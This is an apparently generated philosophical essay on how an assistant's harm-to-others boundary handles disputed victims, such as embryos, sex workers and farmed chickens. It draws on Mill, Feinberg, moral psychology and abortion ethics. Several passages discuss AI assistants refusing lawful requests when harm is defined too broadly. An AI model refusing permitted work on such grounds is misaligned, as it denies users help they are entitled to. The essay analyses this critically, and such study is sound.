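# Disputed Victims: When the Moral Question Is Whether Anyone Is Harmed

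## Harm to others as the limit on an assistant's help

Many accounts of how an AI assistant should behave start from the principle that it should serve each user's own ends, whatever its makers think of them, unless doing so would harm someone else. This limit is the harm boundary. It gives clear guidance when everyone agrees on who would be hurt, as when a user asks for help emptying a neighbour's bank account, but much less when people disagree about whether there is a victim. For example, many opponents of abortion hold that it kills someone, while many of its defenders hold that, at least early in pregnancy, there is no one to kill. Disputes over sex work and the use of animals can also be about whether there is a victim.

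### Mill's principle and Feinberg's definition

The boundary adapts a limit on force from political philosophy. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over an adult against his will only "to prevent harm to others". His own good, physical or moral, is not enough. Other people may reason with him or beg him to stop, but they may not compel him. Mill meant this harm principle to restrain private citizens as well as governments, since he counted "the moral coercion of public opinion" as compulsion alongside legal penalties. He defended the principle on largely practical grounds, arguing that each person cares most about his own life and knows most about it, and that a majority that interferes in purely personal conduct will probably do so wrongly.

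Mill thought that some losses to others do not justify interference. Whoever wins a competitive examination gains from the losers' disappointment, but society gives the losers no remedy unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. Mill also placed within the sphere of liberty whatever affects other people only "with their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". He was less definite about who counts as "others". Children lack the liberty he gives adults, but they are still protected from injury, so the principle protects some beings who do not have the liberty it describes. Mill's statement of the principle includes no test for who else it protects.

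It also does not define harm. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg made an influential attempt to do so in *Harm to Others* (1984), the first of four volumes on the moral limits of the criminal law. According to *Taming the Beast*, Marvin Henberg's review of the book, Feinberg proceeded partly by elimination. Physical hurt is too narrow a test. Adding psychological hurt makes the test too broad, because unusually sensitive people suffer from conduct that others are entitled to engage in. It also still misses some harms, because a slander can ruin a man's reputation without his ever learning of it. Feinberg therefore replaced suffering with setbacks to a person's interests, which an outsider can establish whatever the person feels. He thought of interests as a network, and judging how bad a setback is requires looking at the whole network. Losing one's savings, for example, sets back nearly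 every aim one has, though it may serve an interest in having a persevering character.

Feinberg held that "a harm is a wrongfully set-back interest", a formula the political philosopher Collis Tahzib quotes in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*. The wrong consists in violating the person's rights without justification or excuse. This definition excludes natural disasters. Feinberg noted in an earlier paper that an earthquake or a plague can cause enormous harm in the ordinary sense of the word, but that only human beings can "invade" an interest. The definition also excludes setbacks that people cause blamelessly, as when one tennis professional beats another. Feinberg added fifteen maxims to fill it out, including one that excludes setbacks to which the person consented and another that excludes trivial setbacks.

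Each half of the formula can occur without the other, so it helps to have a separate word for each. A setback is a worsening of a being's interests, whether or not anyone acted wrongly. A wrong is a violation of what someone owes to a being, and it can occur without any setback. In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025) mention laws that forbid an ethnic minority to travel within a state. Such laws disrespect even those members of the minority who would never have left their village, and most people would say the laws wrong them.

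The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Limits of Law* describes the attraction of a "purely empirical" concept of harm, one that people of every outlook could apply without compromising what they hold dear. Feinberg gave up on finding one. Because his definition of harm includes "wrongful", nobody can say what counts as harm without first saying what people owe one another. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz embraced this result. On his view, one person harms another by denying him what is due to him, and the harm principle has no concrete content until someone attaches a moral theory to it. Tahzib concludes that "harmful" is then shorthand for a conclusion and cannot be the reason for it.

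Some philosophers define harm without using moral terms. On the counterfactual account, an act harms someone if it leaves him worse off than he would otherwise have been. Tahzib offers two counterexamples. In the first, a man buys a coffee to give away, is tempted by the smell, and drinks it himself. The account implies that he has harmed the person who would have received it. In the second, a thug breaks one of his victim's legs when a second thug would otherwise have broken both. The account implies that he has done no harm. These cases are strong evidence against the account, and Tahzib thinks that its rivals fare no better. Some harms can still be recognised without a theory, as the broken leg can, but the cases at issue here are harder.

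### From coercion to help

Mill wrote about compulsion, and an assistant that declines a request compels nobody, so it takes some steps to get from his principle to a rule about help. Mill supplied the first step himself. He thought that if a person is free to do something because any bad effects fall on him alone, other people may advise him to do it: "Whatever it is permitted to do, it must be permitted to advise to do." He hesitated only over advisers with a financial stake in what they recommend. He wrote that society must tolerate fornication and gambling, but after setting out the arguments on both sides, he declined to decide whether a person should be free to be a pimp or to keep a gambling-house. Although companies sell access to assistants, a general-purpose assistant is a poor match for Mill's pimp, because its maker typically earns no more when it writes an advertisement for sex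 than when it writes a recipe.

This establishes only that helping is permissible. Mill left everyone free to avoid people whose conduct they dislike, and to prefer others when handing out favours. A human copywriter who turns down all work from escorts infringes no liberty that Mill defended. The harm boundary is more demanding because it makes help the default and harm the ground for withholding it, so it needs further support. Part of that support comes from liberal neutrality, the view that institutions should not act on contested judgements about how to live. Developers have also come to see refusal as having downsides. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces the rules for Anthropic's assistant Claude, which compare it to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. Under those rules, an unhelpful answer is not automatically safe. Scale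 provides another argument. If a handful of systems answer requests from a large part of the public, a refusal common to all of them begins to resemble the pressure of opinion that Mill feared. The resemblance is only partial, because users can still turn to other people, books and search engines.

McLeod and colleagues split Mill's principle into two claims. The first is that preventing harm to others is a reason for coercion, though other considerations may outweigh it. The second, which they reject, is that nothing else is a reason for coercion. A strict harm boundary adopts both claims but no longer lets other considerations outweigh harm. In Mill's scheme, society may find harm and still decide not to interfere, whereas under a strict boundary a finding of harm always means the user gets no help. A definition of harm that is slightly too wide therefore does more damage in an assistant's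 rules than it would in Mill's essay.

### Three requests and three questions

Three people write to an assistant. A patient wants help finding a clinic, booking an appointment and planning travel for a first-trimester abortion. A woman who sells sex wants an advertisement and a routine for screening new clients. A farmer wants a stocking plan for a shed of 20,000 chickens raised for meat. All three are acting within the law, but some people think each of them is asking for help in harming someone.

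An allegation of that kind has three parts, and each part answers a different question.

- The status question: does the being have moral status? That is, does it matter morally for its own sake, as a bearer of rights, a bearer of interests or an object of intrinsic value?
- The setback question: does the act make the being worse off?
- The wrong question: does the act violate something that someone owes to the being?

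A victim in the full sense is a being for which the answer to each question is yes. A disputed victim is one whose status as a victim is the subject of the moral disagreement.

Feinberg's formula covers only setback and wrong. Moral status enters his theory through the word "persons", because the principle he defended concerns harm to "persons other than the actor", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it. The wording of rules for assistants can also limit who counts as a victim. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) lists a principle headed "Do no harm" that protects "a human being". That rule excludes chickens, and whether it covers embryos depends on how one reads "human being".

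The abortion request mainly raises the status question, which usually comes first in the public argument. Two people can agree that the procedure ends the embryo's life, and that ending a life in this way would gravely wrong any being with the moral standing of a newborn child, yet disagree about whether an embryo has that standing. If it has none, destroying it is like damaging a painting, which may wrong the owner but not the painting. The other two questions also arise, since some people grant the embryo moral status but deny that a woman wrongs it by ending a pregnancy. Feinberg found prenatal harm, like harm to the dead, hard enough to single out for treatment.

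In the cases of the advertisement and the screening routine, the alleged victim is the user herself, and no one seriously doubts that she matters. People mainly dispute whether selling sex makes her worse off, and this is hard to settle partly because "worse off" needs a comparison. Critics might compare her life now with her life before she began, while defenders might compare it with the life she would lead otherwise, perhaps on a cleaner's wages or on none. A third approach makes no comparison and defines harm as being in a state that is bad in itself, such as pain or disease. These approaches can give different answers on the same facts. Feinberg's network of interests adds a complication, since the work may advance her interest in a secure income while setting back another.

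Even if a woman who sells sex is worse off for it, on Feinberg's maxim a setback that she freely accepted is no harm. Feinberg thought that a person's life belongs to that person "and to no one else" (quoted in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*), so she must decide which risks to run with it. A critic has to argue that her consent is defective, that even sound consent does not settle the matter, or that the trade harms someone else. Mill accepted the second argument in one case. He held that no one can validly sell himself into slavery, because the sale gives up the very freedom that makes consent worth respecting. Whether selling sex is similar is a separate question, and Mill, who said that fornication "must be tolerated", did not suggest that it is.

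The stocking plan mainly raises the question of whether the farmer wrongs the chickens. A person may grant that chickens have some moral status and that crowding and early slaughter set back their interests, yet deny that the farmer violates anything he owes them. The grounds that excuse the tennis player can't support this denial, since chickens do not enter competitions or give consent. It has to rest on some view about what humans owe to animals, and the farmer's critics reject that view. The degree of moral status also matters here, since many people who think that chickens matter think that they matter much less than people do.

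The remaining disagreements about these requests are more familiar. Some are about facts, such as whether this screening routine keeps violent clients away or how many birds will die in the shed at a given density. Evidence can in principle answer such questions, but two people who accept all the same evidence may still disagree about who the victims are. The two kinds of question do overlap. Someone who thinks moral status depends on the capacity to feel pain will want to know what neurologists have found out about fetuses, but neurologists have not shown that moral status depends on that capacity.

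In other disagreements, both sides accept that an action causes harm but differ over how much that harm counts against the user's reasons for acting. They may agree, for example, that a motorway will worsen some residents' asthma but disagree about whether the shorter journeys justify this harm. Developers' rules tend to be most explicit about considerations of this sort. The rules in *SIGMA* (2026) direct an assistant to weigh a harm's probability, severity and reversibility, and the number of people it would affect. These considerations are sensible once we know who can be harmed, but they do not help us find that out. Both sides of the abortion debate agree that a completed abortion is virtually certain to end an embryo's life, so estimating the probability of that outcome does not settle whether the embryo can be harmed.

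### The scope problem

Even when the victims are not in dispute, it is hard to decide how broadly to define "harm". McLeod and colleagues call this the scope problem. The definition has to be narrow enough that preventing harm does not become a pretext for suppressing whatever people dislike, but broad enough to include the real harms that people and other beings suffer.

It is easy to define harm too broadly. If we count someone as harmed whenever a desire of his goes unfulfilled, then a religious believer who is offended by what others do in private, and who wants them to stop, is a victim of their conduct, as The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* points out. Each of the three requests would have thousands of such victims. Mill's answer was that a person's feeling for his own opinion is no more on a par with another's offence at his holding it than an owner's wish to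 keep his purse is with a thief's wish to take it. Treating immorality itself as a harm also makes the definition too broad. Feinberg observed in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* that the dilemma over whether the law should enforce morality does not arise if we assume that all immoral conduct is socially harmful. But that assumption leaves nothing of the liberty that the harm principle was supposed to protect. A generic constitution for assistants printed in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) comes close to making the same assumption, since its article on harmlessness covers "moral harm" and indirect or downstream harms as well as physical ones.

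McLeod and colleagues try to define the scope of harm by starting from needs. On their account, an agent can harm a being by damaging it in a way that removes, weakens or blocks the development of its powers to meet its needs, or by creating surroundings that stop it from developing or fully using those powers. For people, the relevant powers include the ability to judge what is just and to form a conception of a good life. Their main example is a jaguar. Breaking its tooth harms it in the first way, and keeping it in a zoo typically harms it in the second, however well the keepers feed it, because it can no longer hunt. Offence does neither. It depends on the offended person's attitude to what someone else has done, whereas an act can harm a being that knows nothing about it.

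This account is a persuasive answer to the problem of offence. It also helps classify some of the objections to the woman's advertisement. Critics who say the trade damages her capacity to look after herself are alleging harm, while those who say such advertisements express contempt for women are alleging disrespect, which may be serious but is not harm on this account.

This account helps much less with disputed victims. McLeod and colleagues want a notion of harm that applies to every living thing, including organisms without consciousness, and they let the moral importance of a need depend on the moral importance of whoever has it. By the reasoning about the jaguar, a crowded shed probably harms the farmer's chickens, but a thistle can be harmed too. We would still have to ask which of these harms gives anyone a reason to stop, and the answer depends on the moral status of chickens and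 thistles. The account is less clear about embryos. It covers beings that "can become persons", which seems to include embryos, but McLeod and colleagues also say that a general theory of harm should arguably be neutral on whether death harms the organism that dies.

The charge of settling by fiat is that an assistant with a harm boundary must take a side in these disputes. If it helps, it treats the alleged victim as no victim, and if it refuses, it treats the allegation as true. Whoever draws the boundary therefore decides a contested moral question through the wording of a rule, without arguing for the decision.

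## Whether moral disagreement is disagreement about victims

The charge of settling by fiat matters more if disputed victims are common. Some psychologists think that people who disagree about what is wrong nearly always disagree about who is getting hurt. Others reply that people condemn plenty of acts that hurt nobody, and often mention victims only when asked for a reason. A rule based on harm will work differently depending on which account of how people think is closer to the truth.

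### Dyadic morality

The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray defend the first view in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018). They introduce it with a made-up verb. People who read that a man "intentionally gished the little girl, who cried" judge that he did something immoral, although they have no idea what gishing is. The sentence describes someone acting on purpose and someone vulnerable suffering. Schein and Gray think that people use this two-part pattern, or dyad, as a mental template, and condemn an act more strongly the better it fits. The act must also break a norm and provoke bad feeling, but those two conditions aren't enough. An adult who spits in his own soup before eating it meets both, but his behaviour lacks the force of a moral offence because, on their account, he harms no one.

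"Harm" here means perceived harm, which people usually see at a glance and always as a matter of degree. It requires two minds, one that seems able to plan and intend and another that seems able to feel. Nobody can look inside another mind, so people can disagree about both. Schein and Gray say that opponents of abortion see a vulnerable child, while defenders see cells with no mind. They also describe a writer's interviews with two turkey farmers. One keeps birds in tiny cages with their beaks and claws seared off and sees no harm in it, while the other believes his birds have a rich mental life and hates the idea of hurting them. Critics of pornography think the industry exploits its performers, while defenders think the performers use it to make a reasonable living.

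When Schein and Gray asked people for an example of something morally wrong, more than 90% named a harmful act such as murder or abuse. Perceived harm also correlates with condemnation of acts that look like offences against purity. The correlation was 0.70 in one study of such acts, which included selling one's soul and rolling around in urine.

A correlation like that does not show which comes first, and Schein and Gray hold that each influences the other. Someone who already thinks an act is wrong tends to find a victim for it, which they call dyadic completion. Seeing a victim then makes the act look worse. *Moralization and Harmification* uses this loop to explain why people have come to see more harm and more wrong in matters as different as cigarette smoking and animal rights.

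### Assumptions of vulnerability

The theory that everyone's morality is about harm still has to explain why American liberals and conservatives condemn different things. Jake Womick, Emily Kubin, Gray and colleagues propose that the two groups differ in their "assumptions of vulnerability", meaning their beliefs about who is especially easy to harm. The team ran 12 studies with more than 6,000 participants, and Dolan (2026) describes each study in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*.

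Most of the studies compare four kinds of possible victim: the environment, marginalised groups such as immigrants and transgender people, powerful people such as police officers and chief executives, and the divine. In one study, 932 people rated the vulnerability of three examples of each kind and judged scenarios in which someone mistreated them. Liberals rated the environment and the marginalised as more vulnerable than conservatives did, and conservatives gave higher ratings to the powerful and the divine. The pattern recurred among 1,832 religious Americans and among 403 people who read only abstract definitions of the four kinds. Individuals' ratings barely changed over a week, and they predicted which charities people chose when the researchers promised to donate real money.

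People on the far left and the far right both ranked transgender people and immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives. They differed mainly over the size of the gap. The far left saw an enormous one, with chief executives almost invulnerable, while the far right saw a much narrower one. Dolan describes the gap in similar terms and gives no figures. The University at Buffalo (2026), where one of the researchers works, says conservatives think all these groups are equally vulnerable. That overstates the finding, because the far right still ranked some groups as more vulnerable than others.

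Vulnerability ratings also predicted condemnation better than political orientation did in a study of 400 people and six scenarios, including students burning an American flag and officials detaining illegal immigrants. But if people supply victims for acts they already condemn, the ratings would predict condemnation even if perceived vulnerability did not cause it. To address this problem, researchers gave 506 people a story about a wealthy executive who refuses money to a homeless person. Participants who first wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable judged his refusal less harshly, and those who wrote about the homeless person's vulnerability judged it more harshly. Thinking about vulnerability can therefore change a moral judgement, at least where nobody doubts that both parties matter.

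Disputed victims are a harder case, because a rating of how vulnerable someone is to "harm, victimization, and mistreatment" combines three questions: whether they have moral status, whether they are set back, and whether they are wronged. A conservative who rates police officers higher than a liberal does may think only that police work is dangerous. Someone who rates God as vulnerable is making a very different claim. The team's preliminary studies come closest to the dispute over embryos. In them, people granted higher moral status to whatever they saw as more vulnerable, and conservatives saw fetuses as especially vulnerable. None of the four headings is specifically for sex workers or farm animals.

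The theory also risks being true by definition. Gray and Kubin, in *Victimhood*, define a victim as someone harmed "without good reason, justification, or precedent". Their example is capital punishment, which 64% of American adults support for murder. A supporter can agree that an execution harms the murderer without regarding him as a victim. On this definition, calling someone a victim already means judging that he was treated unjustifiably, so people who disagree about the act will disagree about the victim. The word "wrongful" built the same kind of judgment into Feinberg's definition of harm. A more informative claim would be that people disagree morally because they disagree about who can suffer and how much. The death penalty is a counterexample, since both sides know that the prisoner dies.

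### The harmless-wrong experiments

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has long argued that harm is only part of what people moralise. For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia, Porto Alegre in Brazil's richer south, and Recife in its poorer north-east. In each city they recruited thirty adults and thirty children from a well-off group, and the same numbers from a poor one. The well-off adults were university students.

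The interviewers told stories about private acts, which the researchers had written to offend without the acts hurting anyone. In one, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. In another, a son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, and then doesn't. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. The last story, told only to adults, was about a man who has sex with a dead chicken from the supermarket before cooking and eating it.

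After each story, the interviewers asked participants how wrong the act was and why, whether it hurt anyone, and whether seeing it would bother them. They then asked whether someone should stop or punish the actor, and whether a country where people often did this had a bad custom. They used these last two questions to distinguish moral condemnation from distaste and from local convention. The adults answered as follows.

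| Story | Saw a possible victim | Would stop or punish the actor | Thought the custom bad anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 20% | 34% | 35% |
| Broken promise | 34% | 20% | 42% |
| Dog | 33% | 45% | 36% |
| Kissing siblings | 59% | 64% | 45% |
| Chicken | 45% | 64% | 64% |

In every story but the broken promise, more adults wanted to stop or punish the actor than saw a victim, and many of the victims they did see were the actors themselves. Because these totals could mislead, Haidt and colleagues also looked separately at cases in which a participant said that the act hurt nobody but would be bothersome to see. Students at the University of Pennsylvania favoured stopping or punishing the actor in 16% of those cases, compared with 78% for poorer Philadelphians recruited outside a nearby McDonald's. The groups were small, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance. Outside the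 elite student groups, how much an act bothered people predicted their moral judgements better than whether they thought it harmful.

Haidt (2001) later argued that people usually make moral judgements by quick intuition and construct their reasoning afterwards. The best-known support for this is an unpublished experiment that he and two colleagues conducted in 2000. As Schein and Gray describe it, the experimenters told participants about a loving, consensual and secret sexual relationship between siblings and assured them that it was harmless. Participants condemned it anyway and, when pressed to explain, ran out of things to say. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

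Schein and Gray reply that the participants never believed the story. They cite a 2015 study in which Royzman, Kim and Leeman asked people how believable it was that the siblings' relationship would have no bad consequences. People rejected the premise, even when interviewers argued with them. On this reading, participants in the original experiment fell silent because the experimenters had ruled out their actual reason. Schein and Gray compare them to people asked to explain a fear of flying without mentioning danger. They also asked participants about the victims of acts such as rubbing faeces on a Bible. Those who had to answer quickly saw more harm than those who had time to think. Schein and Gray conclude that seeing harm is the natural response and that judging an act harmless takes effort.

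This is a good reply to the dumbfounding experiment, which depended on participants taking the experimenters' word, but a much weaker one to the 1993 interviews, where the participants themselves said that nobody was hurt. Schein and Gray point out that 59% of the adults in those interviews identified victims of incest, but that figure comes from the kissing story, the only one of the five for which a majority did so. They also urge researchers to accept participants' reports of harm, and by the same standard researchers should accept their reports that there was none. If every such denial is treated as reasoning that masks a perception of harm, it is hard to see what finding could count against the theory. The speeded experiment is some independent evidence for hidden perceptions, although hurried answers may just be cruder.

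The two camps have also reached opposite results about feelings. In the three studies reported in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, Schein, Ritter and Gray found that disgust predicted condemnation largely because disgusting acts seemed harmful. Differences in how researchers ask about harm may explain part of the conflict. Haidt's interviewers asked who was hurt and how, whereas Schein and Gray recommend asking how harmful an act seems. A participant with no victim in mind may still give a high harm rating to express disapproval.

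Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto raised further objections in a reply on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). Gray's group had reported that liberals and conservatives moralise in much the same way, but its samples ranged from 79 to 111 people and it had counted moderates as conservatives, which makes a real difference easy to miss. They added that if conservatives see harm where liberals don't, someone still has to explain why. The vulnerability studies have much larger samples and partly explain the difference, but they don't show where the differing assumptions come from. Haidt, Graham and Ditto conceded that judgements of harm are more common than other moral judgements, certainly in Western cultures, and that people automatically fill in missing victims. The remaining dispute is over whether harm is most of morality or all of it, and the 1993 results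 are good evidence that it is not all.

### Consequences for the harm boundary

To the extent that Gray and his colleagues are right, people on both sides of the abortion debate could accept the harm boundary. But they would agree only on its wording, and would still disagree about whether to help a patient find an abortion clinic.

Womick's team is more hopeful. Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, a team member, argues in the University at Buffalo release that efforts to reduce conflict should address perceptions of vulnerability, for instance through messaging or education, since people's values "aren't that different to begin with". The experiment with the executive suggests this could change minds. But its participants moved towards whichever person they had just written about, so the method could win support for a false claim of vulnerability as easily as for a true one.

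These measurements also can't show which side is right about a particular victim. Schein and Gray accept that perceptions of harm may not match reality, and they give the history of attitudes to masturbation as an example. An anonymous pamphlet of the early 1700s on its "Frightful Consequences" set off a moral panic, and more than a century later the health reformer Dr Kellogg was still quoting a claim that masturbation did more damage than plague, war or smallpox. A survey of his readers would probably have found a close link between perceived harm and condemnation, but it would have revealed nothing about anyone's health. Evidence of bias doesn't settle such questions either. Psychologists have found that people are more willing to deny that an animal has a mind after eating a similar one. That is a reason to distrust a diner's confidence about chickens, but we have to study chickens to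 learn what they feel.

Haidt's view creates a different problem, because if harm is the only objection that counts, anyone who dislikes a request for some other reason has an incentive to present the dislike as a claim about harm. The adults in the 1993 interviews readily named victims, including "the country" for the flag and the mother's spirit for the broken promise. A user who thinks an assistant should not write an escort's advertisement because selling sex is degrading will be more persuasive if they say the advertisement endangers women. The complaint may be sincere, since both camps accept that people who condemn an act tend to see victims in it. It may also be true, so whoever applies the boundary has to check the alleged harm rather than dismiss it because of the motive behind it.

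A harm boundary gives no weight to objections that people don't translate into claims of harm. Many of the poorer adults in Recife and Philadelphia raised such objections, saying that an act hurt nobody but was still wrong. Of the six groups of adults, the students at the University of Pennsylvania made judgements that came closest to a harm boundary.

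## Whether embryos and fetuses can be harmed

Psychologists can measure who sees a victim in an abortion, but they can't measure whether there is one. Philosophers have tried to settle that question by argument. They disagree about whether abortion wrongs a victim, and those who doubt that it does give different reasons. Some deny that an embryo has moral status. Others set its status aside and deny that dying makes it worse off. Judith Jarvis Thomson granted the fetus a right to life for the sake of argument, but still denied that a woman who ends a pregnancy necessarily wrongs it.

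The patient who wants help finding a clinic is in her first trimester, which ends at about thirteen weeks. Doctors use "embryo" until about eight weeks after fertilisation and "fetus" after that, though philosophers often use "fetus" for both.

### Rights from conception

John Finnis, Robert George and Patrick Lee argue, without religious premises, that human beings have full moral status from conception. In Lee (2017), *Having a Rational Nature as the Basis for Being a Subject of Rights*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

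1. Each of us is a human organism.
2. That organism began to exist at conception, so each of us was once an embryo.
3. We have basic rights because we are beings with a rational nature, and a being has its nature for as long as it exists.
4. Human embryos therefore have basic rights, including a right to life.

Most of Lee's argument defends the third step. People have rights while asleep, when they aren't reasoning or making choices, so rights must depend on some capacity for those activities. Lee distinguishes two kinds of capacity. A student can truthfully say she can run a marathon if she could do it after eight or ten weeks of training. Lee argues that an embryo can reason in a similar sense, because it has a "radical capacity" that it will develop if nothing stops it. On this view, an adult's ability to reason straight away is the same power at a later stage. Lee concludes that anyone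 who reserves rights for the later stage is treating beings of one kind in radically different ways because of a mere difference of degree. In *Embryo Research Ethics*, George and Tollefsen (2023) likewise ground human rights in natural capacities, whether or not a person can exercise them yet. In *Capacity, harm and experience in the life of persons as equals*, Finnis (2013) argues against the idea that nobody has rights without experiencing the harm, because it would imply that we have no right not to be killed in our sleep.

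The strongest objection accepts that we were once embryos but denies that we mattered as much then as we do now. DeGrazia (2008) presses it against another defender of rights from conception in *Must We Have Full Moral Status Throughout Our Existence?*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Abortion* describes a case from Michael Tooley that supports the objection. Suppose an injection would turn a kitten into a cat as intelligent as an adult human. Someone who had just given the injection could permissibly neutralise it before it took effect, so the prospect of full moral status does not seem to confer that status in advance. Lee could reply that the serum gives the kitten a power foreign to its nature, whereas an embryo develops itself. This reply keeps his view consistent, but it assumes the point in dispute, that a being's nature matters more than what it can yet do.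 His complaint about degrees is also weaker than it looks, because large differences of degree can justify very different treatment, and an early embryo, which has no brain, differs enormously from an adult.

McMahan, in *Killing Embryos for Stem Cell Research*, disputes the second step instead. He argues that we never existed as embryos, partly because the claim that we did conflicts with common beliefs about identical twins. An early embryo can split in two, and the twins cannot both be the original embryo, since they are distinct from each other. But embryos split only in the first two weeks or so, before most women know they are pregnant. Twinning therefore raises more doubt about embryos in a laboratory dish than about the patient's.

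Another objection is based on miscarriage, which ends at least ten per cent of pregnancies. If each miscarriage killed a being with full moral status, miscarriage would be the worst public health crisis we face, yet hardly anyone treats it as one. This is good evidence that few people fully believe in rights from conception, but weaker evidence that the belief is false. Infants mattered even in the many past societies where more than a tenth of them died.

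### The loss of a future

Marquis (1989), in *Why Abortion Is Immoral*, tried to show that abortion is wrong without relying on the idea of personhood. He started with a case nobody disputes, the wrongness of killing an adult, and asked what explains it. He answered that killing takes away all the experiences, projects and enjoyments that would have made up the victim's future. He concluded that a typical fetus has a future of that kind too, so killing it is seriously wrong unless the justification is as strong as we would require for killing an adult.

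Marquis claimed that having such a future is enough to make killing wrong, but allowed that there may be other reasons not to kill. His theory easily explains why it is wrong to kill infants, which theories based on self-awareness struggle to do. It also explains why it is wrong to kill a teenager who currently has no wish to live. It leaves open whether some animals have futures enough like ours for killing them to be seriously wrong.

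The argument relies on the counterfactual account of harm, despite the problems Tahzib found with it. Ekendahl and Johansson (2021), in *Does Abortion Harm the Fetus?*, call it the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone by the amount it lowers their lifetime well-being. If a woman dies in a crash at 40 and would otherwise have lived happily to 80, the crash harms her by the value of those forty years. By the same measure, an abortion deprives a fetus of almost an entire life.

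The account has trouble with some other cases, such as a couple who create a child who is certain to be miserable. They seem to harm her, yet she would not have been better off without their act, because she would not have existed. This difficulty does not carry over directly to abortion, because an embryo already exists when someone ends its life.

Critics have asked whether Marquis's argument would also condemn contraception. He replied that contraception deprives nothing of a future. Choosing either the sperm or the egg as the victim would be arbitrary, and counting both would produce two lost futures instead of one. Nor can the victim be the sperm and egg together, he argued, because before fertilisation there are hundreds of millions of possible pairs and no actual one. Norcross (1990), in *Killing, Abortion, and Contraception*, thinks the pair is the most promising candidate for the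 thing deprived of a future. Marquis's reply is less convincing in a fertility clinic, where a technician may already have picked out one sperm to inject into one egg. Marquis would then have to say that two cells are not yet a single individual with a future to lose.

A deeper objection is that a loss gives us a strong moral reason only if the loser matters morally. Marquis's argument would then need the premise about moral status that it was meant to avoid. His comparison with cruelty to animals partly answers this. We conclude that hurting a dog is wrong because it makes the dog suffer, without first establishing that the dog is a person. He thinks we can reason in the same way from what a fetus would lose.

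Paul Bassen argued that an embryo, like a plant, cannot be a victim because it has no mental life. Marquis replied that killing someone who is unconscious for a month would certainly victimise him. But that patient had a mental life before he lost consciousness. Lee offers a harder case, in which a brain disease puts a man in a coma and permanently erases his memories and skills. He will wake but have to learn everything again, including how to walk and talk. It still seems wrong to kill him, and Lee thinks the clearest explanation is the future he would have had. This is the best example on Marquis's side, although some of our reluctance to kill the man may come from respect for his earlier wishes or for the people who love him.

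### Interests that depend on psychological connection

Jeff McMahan accepts that a death can be bad because of the future it prevents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that how much this future matters to the individual now depends on how closely her present mind is connected to the mind that would enjoy it. These connections include memories, desires and intentions that carry over. He calls the resulting interest a time-relative interest.

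This works like a discount. Suppose an adult has goods worth 100 ahead of her, and her connection to them is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Her present interest in them is then 90. A being with a connection of 0.01 has an interest of 1 in the same goods. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the connection so precisely. A fetus that is not yet conscious has no connection to its future, so it has no interest in it. A fetus that has just become conscious has almost no interest in its future, since it will remember nothing of its present life.

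Ekendahl and Johansson find it hard to believe that an event could make an individual's life much worse and yet do no harm because a psychological link is missing. Lee's coma patient makes this harder to believe, since he too has hardly any connection to the life he would wake to. The view also implies that killing an infant is less seriously objectionable than killing a person, unless some independent objection applies, because newborns have only weak links to their future selves. McMahan accepts this implication, with "certain important qualifications", in *On Harming and Killing* (2005), though many people will take it as a reason to reject the view.

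### Consciousness as the threshold

A simpler position is that a being has no interests until it is conscious. Nothing can matter to it before then, so an early abortion has no victim. In *Where's the Body?*, Derin (2022) defends a version of this position that he calls the Victim Requirement. It holds that killing is wrong only if it has a victim, and that a victim must be an identifiable being in the midst of a chain of psychological connections. Derin adapts the idea of this chain from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that what matters in survival is the continuation of a mental life.

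Derin compares two patients who each receive a lethal dose of morphine, one brain-dead and the other with a healthy brain. Almost everyone thinks killing the second patient is far worse, though the drug stops a living body in both cases. Derin infers that killing is wrong because of what it does to a mind. People who are asleep or in a reversible coma still count, because their chain of experience began earlier and will resume.

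Derin cites neurological work from 1996 and 2014 to argue that fetal consciousness begins between 22 weeks and birth, and concludes that abortion cannot be wrong before at least 22 weeks. Ekendahl and Johansson report a scientific consensus that the capacity for mental life appears around week 20. Peter Singer, in a passage quoted in *Pro-abortion arguments based on non-sentience*, mentions a suggestion that pain may begin at 18 weeks. All of these dates fall after the first trimester, so the disagreement makes no difference to the patient's request.

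The main objection is that the Victim Requirement gives too much weight to a moment of past experience. Suppose a fetus was conscious for one second early in pregnancy and then not again until week 22. Derin accepts that it would meet the requirement during the gap, but says that killing it might still be permissible because its connection to its later self would be so weak. This answer is sensible, but it makes the permissibility of killing depend largely on the strength of that connection, as McMahan's view does. Lee and Marquis would add that a being can lose a great deal before it is aware of anything.

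Many people reject any sharp threshold. According to *Two kinds of embryo research*, the most common position is gradualism, the view that a fetus gains moral status as pregnancy goes on and that later abortions need stronger reasons. On that view, the patient's embryo may matter a little.

### No level of well-being

Ekendahl and Johansson offer a different reason for denying harm, one that does not depend on whether we were once embryos. It has three steps:

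1. An event can harm an individual only if that individual has a lifetime level of well-being. They call this the Well-Being Requirement.
2. An individual has a lifetime level only if she is well or badly off to some degree, even a neutral one, at some time.
3. A fetus aborted before about week 20 is never well off to any degree. It feels no pleasure or pain and has no desires.

Ekendahl and Johansson argue that an early fetus has no level of well-being, not even zero. They compare it to an ordinary computer, which has no money and no debts. It would be odd to call the computer richer than a bankrupt person, because it lacks the capacity to be rich or poor and so has no place on the scale of wealth. In their view, Lee's "radical capacity" does not give the fetus a level of well-being either, since a computer that was going to develop the capacity for wealth one day would still not be richer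 than the bankrupt person now.

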